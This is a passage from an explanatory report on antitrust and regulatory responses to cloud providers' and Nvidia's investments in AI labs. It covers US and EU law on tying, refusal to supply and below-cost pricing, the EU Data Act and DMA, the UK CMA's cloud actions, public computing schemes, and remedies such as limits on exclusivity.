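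The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, which began in late 2024 and covers cloud computing, software licences and AI, also raises tying questions. Cloud companies complain that Microsoft charges customers more to run its business software on rival clouds than on Azure. An independent lab might object if Microsoft used Office to push Copilot onto businesses. Microsoft can reply that customers benefit from having AI inside the programs they already use. The inquiry had led to no publicly known charges by December 2026.

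### Refusal to supply

US companies, even monopolists, are generally free to choose their customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which the owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court took this as a sign that the company was giving up profit to damage a competitor. In 2004 the Court said that decision was close to the limit of what the law forbids.

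If a cloud provider refused to supply a lab with machines, the lab would first have to prove that the provider was a monopolist, which usually means having well over half of the market. None of the three largest clouds seems to have that much. Nvidia does have that share of the market for data-centre GPUs, and in an extreme shortage a court might listen to a claim that Nvidia had cut off an existing customer to protect a lab it partly owned. A new lab that had never bought from Nvidia would have a much weaker claim.

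The law is also least useful when data centres are full, which is when refusal is most tempting. In the earlier foreclosure example, a provider with spare machines gave up 40 cents on each dollar of computing power it refused to sell, and a court might find that sacrifice suspicious. A provider with full data centres gave up only 2 cents, so the lab would have little evidence of a sacrifice and the provider would have an ordinary explanation for refusing.

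### Pricing below cost

The US test for predatory pricing comes from the 1993 case *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. Brooke Group, a cigarette maker, had started selling cheap generic cigarettes. It accused its rival of selling generics at a loss to force it to raise its prices. The Supreme Court ruled that a claimant must prove two things:

1. The defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs. Courts often use the extra cost of making the additional products, which leaves out most fixed costs.
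2. The defendant was likely to recover its losses later by charging more than a competitive price.

Brooke Group lost on the second part because the cigarette market had several large companies, and they would all have had to keep prices high for long enough to recover the losses.

This test is a poor fit for cheap computing power sold to a lab, and the first problem is deciding whose costs matter. Suppose the computing power for a million tokens costs a cloud provider $3. It charges its favoured lab $4 and other labs $5, and the favoured lab sells the tokens for $4.50. A lab without a backer would lose 50 cents at that price, even before its other costs. But neither the provider nor the favoured lab is pricing below its own costs. Treating them as one company wouldn't help the claimant, since their joint cost would be $3 and their price $4.50.

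A claimant could argue that the provider also subsidised the lab by paying too much for its shares. The real price of the computing power would then be

Real price = fees paid by the lab − amount the provider overpaid for its shares

In the deal described at the start, the real price was below the provider's $6 billion cost only if the shares it bought for $10 billion were worth less than $6 billion at the time. Because Amazon's stake in Anthropic later rose in value, a claim that Amazon overpaid for it would be very hard to win.

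The second part of the test is harder to meet. A backer can recover its money if its shares in the lab rise in value, even if no one raises prices to customers. The shares could rise simply because the lab makes a better product. A claimant would have to show that the subsidy was likely to lead to higher prices later, and that new competitors would not bring them down.

In the earlier price-war example, the richer lab recovered its losses after three years of higher prices. Courts also count what the money could have earned elsewhere, which at 9% interest extends the recovery to a little over four years. Open-weight models currently catch up with the best closed ones in months, so four years without serious competition is hard to imagine, at least for routine work.

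Free credits for startups come closer to pricing below cost, since the price is zero. If tokens cost a lab 40 cents for each dollar of list price, a $500,000 grant costs it $200,000. If the startup then pays $50,000 a month, the lab's margin would cover that cost in about seven months. But the lab would recover the money at its normal price, as companies do after a free trial. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete to offer these credits, which makes it less likely that either could raise prices afterwards.

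### How European Union law differs

EU law is stricter with dominant companies, which have a special responsibility not to distort competition. It generally presumes that a company with at least half of a market is dominant, though a smaller share can be enough if other evidence points to dominance. Nvidia would probably count as dominant in AI chips, but it is much less clear that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would in AI computing.

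The table compares the rules on prices and access.

| Conduct | United States | European Union, dominant companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The claimant must show that the seller is likely to recover its losses | The claimant does not have to show this |
| Refusing to supply | Usually legal, even for a monopolist | Illegal if rivals cannot do without the product and the refusal would eliminate competition; a looser test for some digital platforms |
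| Charging a rival so much for an input that it cannot match one's own retail price | Usually legal if the company has no duty to supply the rival | Can be illegal |
| Charging similar customers different prices | The main law covers goods such as chips but not cloud services | Can be illegal for both goods and services if it distorts competition between the customers |

The third rule matters for cloud providers that sell their own models. Suppose a dominant provider charges a lab $5 for the computing power to produce a million tokens, and sells a million tokens from its own model for $5.50. If the lab has other costs of $1 per million tokens, it loses 50 cents on every million it sells at the provider's price. EU authorities could act against the provider even if it made a profit on both products. In the United States, the Supreme Court rejected this kind of claim in a 2009 case about internet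 access.

The most relevant European precedent on low prices is the Commission's 2019 decision to fine Qualcomm €242 million for selling mobile-data chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE. The Commission found that Qualcomm did this to force out Icera, a young competitor that Nvidia later bought. The General Court upheld nearly all of the fine in 2024. So the Commission can act when a dominant supplier targets a few important customers to shut out a new rival. A similar case against Nvidia would need evidence that it sold chips below cost, which seems unlikely while customers are queuing for them.

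A dominant company can defend itself by showing that its conduct was objectively justified, for example because a large order cost less to serve. Cases also take a long time. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that Google lost its final appeal over its Android licences, in a case the Commission had decided in 2018. The French competition authority said in July 2026 that its long-running investigation of Nvidia was nearly complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

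### The most promising case

On present evidence, the most promising theory is that Nvidia gave customers more chips if they bought its other products. Nvidia has the market power that the cloud companies lack, and the authorities would not need to prove that it sold anything at a loss. But they would need documents or testimony to confirm what unnamed sources have told reporters. Such a case would also do little about the subsidies, because Nvidia could stop tying its products together and still invest in labs.

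Of the ways to challenge the funding deals themselves, a merger case under Section 7 looks the most realistic. The government could act before any competitor failed and would not have to prove a monopoly. Its best target would be a stake that came with exclusive supply or access to a competitor's plans, and it could challenge those rights without forcing the backer to withdraw its investment. It would still need evidence that customers are likely to pay more or get worse products as a result, and the public record so far contains very little such evidence.

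## What governments could change, and what it would cost

By December 2026 the European Union and the UK were trying to make it easier for customers to leave a large cloud provider, but neither had limited how much such a provider may invest in an AI lab. Leaving these investments unlimited looks sensible on present evidence, because rules on exclusive supply and confidential information would address the clearest risks in these deals and probably deter less investment than a ban on shareholdings.

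The main proposals address different problems.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who has backed it | Makes most sense if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of deal terms | Outsiders cannot see what labs pay | US Justice Department, for Google's new AI investments | Nobody knows how large the subsidies are |
| Limits on exclusivity | Labs cannot use other suppliers | Corrigan | Contracts shut out smaller clouds |
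| Equal treatment | A backer favours its own lab | Scholars cited by the OECD | Favouritism is common |
| Barriers around confidential data | A backer learns a rival's plans | China's competition authority, in a 2020 merger | Secrets reach the backer's own model team |
| Easier switching | Leaving a cloud costs too much | EU and UK authorities | Customers would move if they could |
| Limits on cross-ownership | A backer profits when its lab's rivals fail | Sharma | Shareholdings cause the favouritism |
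| Public computing power | Small labs cannot afford machines | Experts cited by Corrigan | Cost is the main barrier |

### Disclosure

An authority could require cloud providers to report what each large lab pays, how long it waits for machines and what it promises in return. These reports would supply most of the evidence missing from the earlier price and access comparisons, so they would be useful whichever view is right.

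Publishing the prices could raise them, though. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers actually charged, and average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, apparently because the suppliers could see and match one another's discounts. Three large cloud providers could do the same. Confidential reports to a competition authority would avoid most of this risk, but rival labs and researchers could not check the reports.

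### Equal treatment

Telephone networks have often had to serve competitors on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Some scholars want similar duties for dominant suppliers of AI infrastructure, such as chip makers. The OECD doubts that they suit such a fast-moving industry, and notes that a "fair" price would be hard to define for a product with huge research costs.

A provider can also comply with an equal-pricing rule by raising its lowest price. Suppose it sells 80 million units of computing to its own lab at $4 each and 20 million to other labs at $5. Charging everyone $4 would cost it $20 million, while charging everyone $5 would bring in another $80 million if nobody bought less. At $5, the other labs would face a weaker competitor, but their own bills would stay the same and customers of the provider's lab might pay more.

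Requiring providers to treat orders in the queue equally avoids that problem. This would help most during a shortage, when a provider can favour its own lab at almost no cost. It could also make providers less willing to build data centres, if they build them partly to get machines for their own models first.

### The EU's rules on leaving a cloud

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has barred cloud providers from charging departing customers more than the cost of moving them. As adopted, it bans these switching charges altogether from 12 January 2027. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early.

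The fee for moving data is trivial for a frontier lab. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Moving them would cost $5,400 at an illustrative 9 cents a gigabyte, whereas Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. The Data Act will probably help ordinary businesses with large databases, and startups whose credits have run out, more than it helps frontier labs.

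A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as the first gatekeepers in cloud computing. The two companies have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026).

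The Digital Markets Act's automatic test requires at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sell to other companies, which makes their individual users hard to count, so the European Commission spent a year investigating instead. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, Amazon and Microsoft are the EU's largest cloud providers, and their proprietary technology makes it difficult for businesses to leave. The Commission thinks their heavy investment in AI services reinforces this.

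Two of the duties clearly fit cloud computing. Gatekeepers must let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and must not stop them from switching between software services offered through the cloud. Kirkwood notes that the law's drafters wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation, into whether the law can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, is still open.

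The DMA also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This could stop Amazon from studying a lab's use of its cloud to improve its own Nova models. The ban probably does not cover what a lab tells Amazon as an investor, and FTC staff found that some of the most sensitive information was shared through the partnerships.

Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but Google Cloud's exemption from these duties matters for competition among AI labs, because Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, sells its own models and holds 13.4% of Anthropic.

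### The UK's slower route

After investigating cloud services for almost two years, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft, each with up to 40% of UK customers' spending, had significant market power. Its inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself when it finished in July 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Instead, the group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to set binding rules for each.

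In March 2026 the authority accepted voluntary steps from both companies, described in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). They agreed to drop data-transfer fees for customers who switch providers, to lower them for customers who use several clouds, and to connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. Mark Boost, head of the smaller UK cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". Boost competes with both companies, but the authority itself concluded in October that the two could do more. In November it began collecting further evidence from cloud developers, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

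The cloud investigation had also confirmed the complaint that Microsoft's business software costs more on rival clouds. By March the CMA had seen no real progress on this, which was one reason it opened a formal investigation of that software in May. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Possible next steps include work on cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes.

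Rules on Microsoft's software could help an independent lab sell an assistant that works as smoothly inside Word or Excel as Microsoft's Copilot, but they would not help the lab get chips.

### Public computing power

A government can also supply computing power itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, data and models, began as a pilot in January 2024. Corrigan notes that private cloud companies run it. Some experts want a cloud that the government would own and operate, which would compete with private providers as the US Postal Service competes with FedEx and UPS. A lab that disliked a private provider's terms could then use the public cloud instead.

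Public plans have been small compared with private spending. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that the full American resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, which is more than $2.6 billion every day and a half. If the resource's average yearly budget all went to renting H100 chips at October's price, it would pay for about 18,000 of them. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

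The EU's plans are larger. By late 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give startups and researchers access to public supercomputers. In February 2025 it announced an initial plan for a €20 billion fund, from public and private sources, for much larger "gigafactories". At that month's exchange rate, the fund would cover about 11 days of the cloud companies' 2026 spending.

These schemes can help universities, and startups that adapt existing models, but they are far too small to support several frontier labs. During a shortage, a government that buys chips takes them from other buyers and pushes up the price. Public money increases the total supply of computing power only if it leads to more chip factories, power stations or data centres.

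Corrigan suggests that governments also fund research into smaller models and publish the results. If that halved the cost of a competitive model, every small lab would benefit without waiting for a government to build anything. But large labs could use the same methods, and might spend the savings on still larger models.

### When a policy can harm users

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, examine when public subsidies and measures to increase competition help customers. Their model has one AI developer and two firms that adapt its technology, like two companies selling rival legal assistants built on OpenAI's models. The developer first sets a fee for adapting the model and another for using it. Each firm then decides how much data to prepare, *V*, and finally sets a price, *p*. Firm 1's sales are

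*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ − θₚ(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *q*₁ + θ_q(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Quality, *q*, equals the original model's quality plus *V*. The two θs measure how readily customers switch to the cheaper or better product. Adapting a model costs the developer *c*_F × *V*² in computing and the firm *c*_V × *V*² in preparing data, so doubling the data quadruples both costs.

A government can raise θₚ by making companies show full prices upfront, or raise θ_q by punishing exaggerated claims about AI products. It can also pay part of the developer's computing bill.

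Stronger price competition helps customers only if *c*_F + 2*c*_V is above a certain level. The table applies the paper's equations to invented costs. The cost of preparing data (*c*_V) is 0.85 throughout, θ_q is 1 and the original model's quality is zero. "Benefit" is the product's value to customers minus what they pay.

| | Product price | Quality added | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
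| Cheap computing (*c*_F = 0.1), weak price competition (θₚ = 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.272 |
| Cheap computing, strong price competition (θₚ = 1) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.260 |
| Expensive computing (*c*_F = 2), weak price competition | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.143 |
| Expensive computing, strong price competition | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.161 |

Price competition lowers prices whether computing is cheap or expensive, but it also thins the firms' margins, so they spend less on improving the product. When computing is cheap, adaptation contributes a lot to quality, and customers lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from the lower price. When computing is expensive, the firms add little quality even without price competition, and customers end up about 12% better off.

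Subsidies always help customers, but they are worth the public money only when computing costs are low. When price competition is weak, each dollar of a small subsidy brings customers about $1.04 of benefit if computing is cheap and 76 cents if it is expensive. A large subsidy can waste money even when costs are low, because it encourages firms to adapt their models too much. Some Chinese cities already pay part of companies' computing bills, up to 30% in Beijing and 50% in Shenzhen.

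The developer always profits from a subsidy, but the firms that use its model can lose. If computing is expensive, they adapt the model little, so a lower adaptation fee saves them little. They still have to prepare more data to keep up with each other, and the developer may raise its fee for using the improved model. Stronger competition on quality always helps customers and the developer but hurts the firms.

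The paper recommends subsidies in fields such as healthcare, where preparing data is expensive. But its propositions imply that subsidies are least worthwhile in those fields, and its equations support the propositions.

Qian and colleagues also leave out the developer's cost of producing answers, which is a large expense in practice. More importantly for the funding deals, their model has only one developer. It suggests that cheaper computing for a lab eventually benefits its customers, but it can't show whether a competing lab would fail as a result.

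### Limits on cross-ownership

Sharma proposes unwinding providers' shareholdings, but if a provider has its own model, this would remove only a small part of its motive to refuse a rival. Separating the cloud business from the company's other operations would deal with the larger part. Corrigan argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft get computing at cost while other developers pay a premium, and that separation would make them compete on more equal terms. But separation could also add a second profit margin between the cloud and the model, which raised what customers paid from $6 to $8 in the earlier example.

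A milder option is to let competition authorities review small shareholdings that the usual merger rules miss. Several have introduced such "call-in" powers, but the OECD warns that using them unpredictably would leave companies unsure which deals are safe.

### Would there be fewer challengers?

Defenders of the funding argue that restricting it would leave Google and Microsoft with fewer rivals, because some labs could not replace the money. This is a serious objection to banning the investments, but a much weaker objection to limiting the conditions attached to them.

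Suppose a cloud provider will pay up to $10 billion for shares in a lab. It values the shares at $8 billion, the profit on the lab's computing orders at $1.5 billion, and the right to be the lab's exclusive supplier and receive inside information at $500 million. If the government banned exclusive supply and the sharing of inside information, the provider would still pay up to $9.5 billion. If the government banned the whole investment, the lab would lose at least $2 billion, assuming other investors also valued the shares at $8 billion, and the full $10 billion if it could find no other investor.

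OpenAI's experience supports limiting exclusivity conditions on investments in AI labs, since it raised $50 billion from Amazon after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply computing. The evidence is weaker for young labs, because the first $1 billion investment, in 2019, made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier, and Microsoft might have refused to invest otherwise. A rule could therefore permit exclusivity for a lab's first two or three years.

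Governments would need to be more cautious about limiting minimum spending commitments, because suppliers rely on these commitments when they build data centres, and a ban could leave labs paying the higher short-notice prices described earlier.

Authorities can allow an investment but restrict its terms, as China did in 2020 when it let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion. Nvidia had to supply customers on fair terms, keep its products compatible with competitors' equipment, protect other companies' confidential information, and keep its chip and networking teams separate. The OECD says China has since reportedly opened a case over whether Nvidia broke these commitments, so an authority that sets conditions also has to be able to check them.

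Some economists would rather governments wait before intervening. Hagiu and Wright, cited by the OECD, expect at least seven large companies to compete at several levels of the AI industry, from chips to applications. Each has a reason to make the levels where it is weak cheaper and more competitive. Corrigan replies that waiting would let today's leaders entrench themselves. If Hagiu and Wright proved right, governments could relatively easily reverse confidential reporting and limits on exclusivity, but they could hardly reverse the separation of a cloud company.
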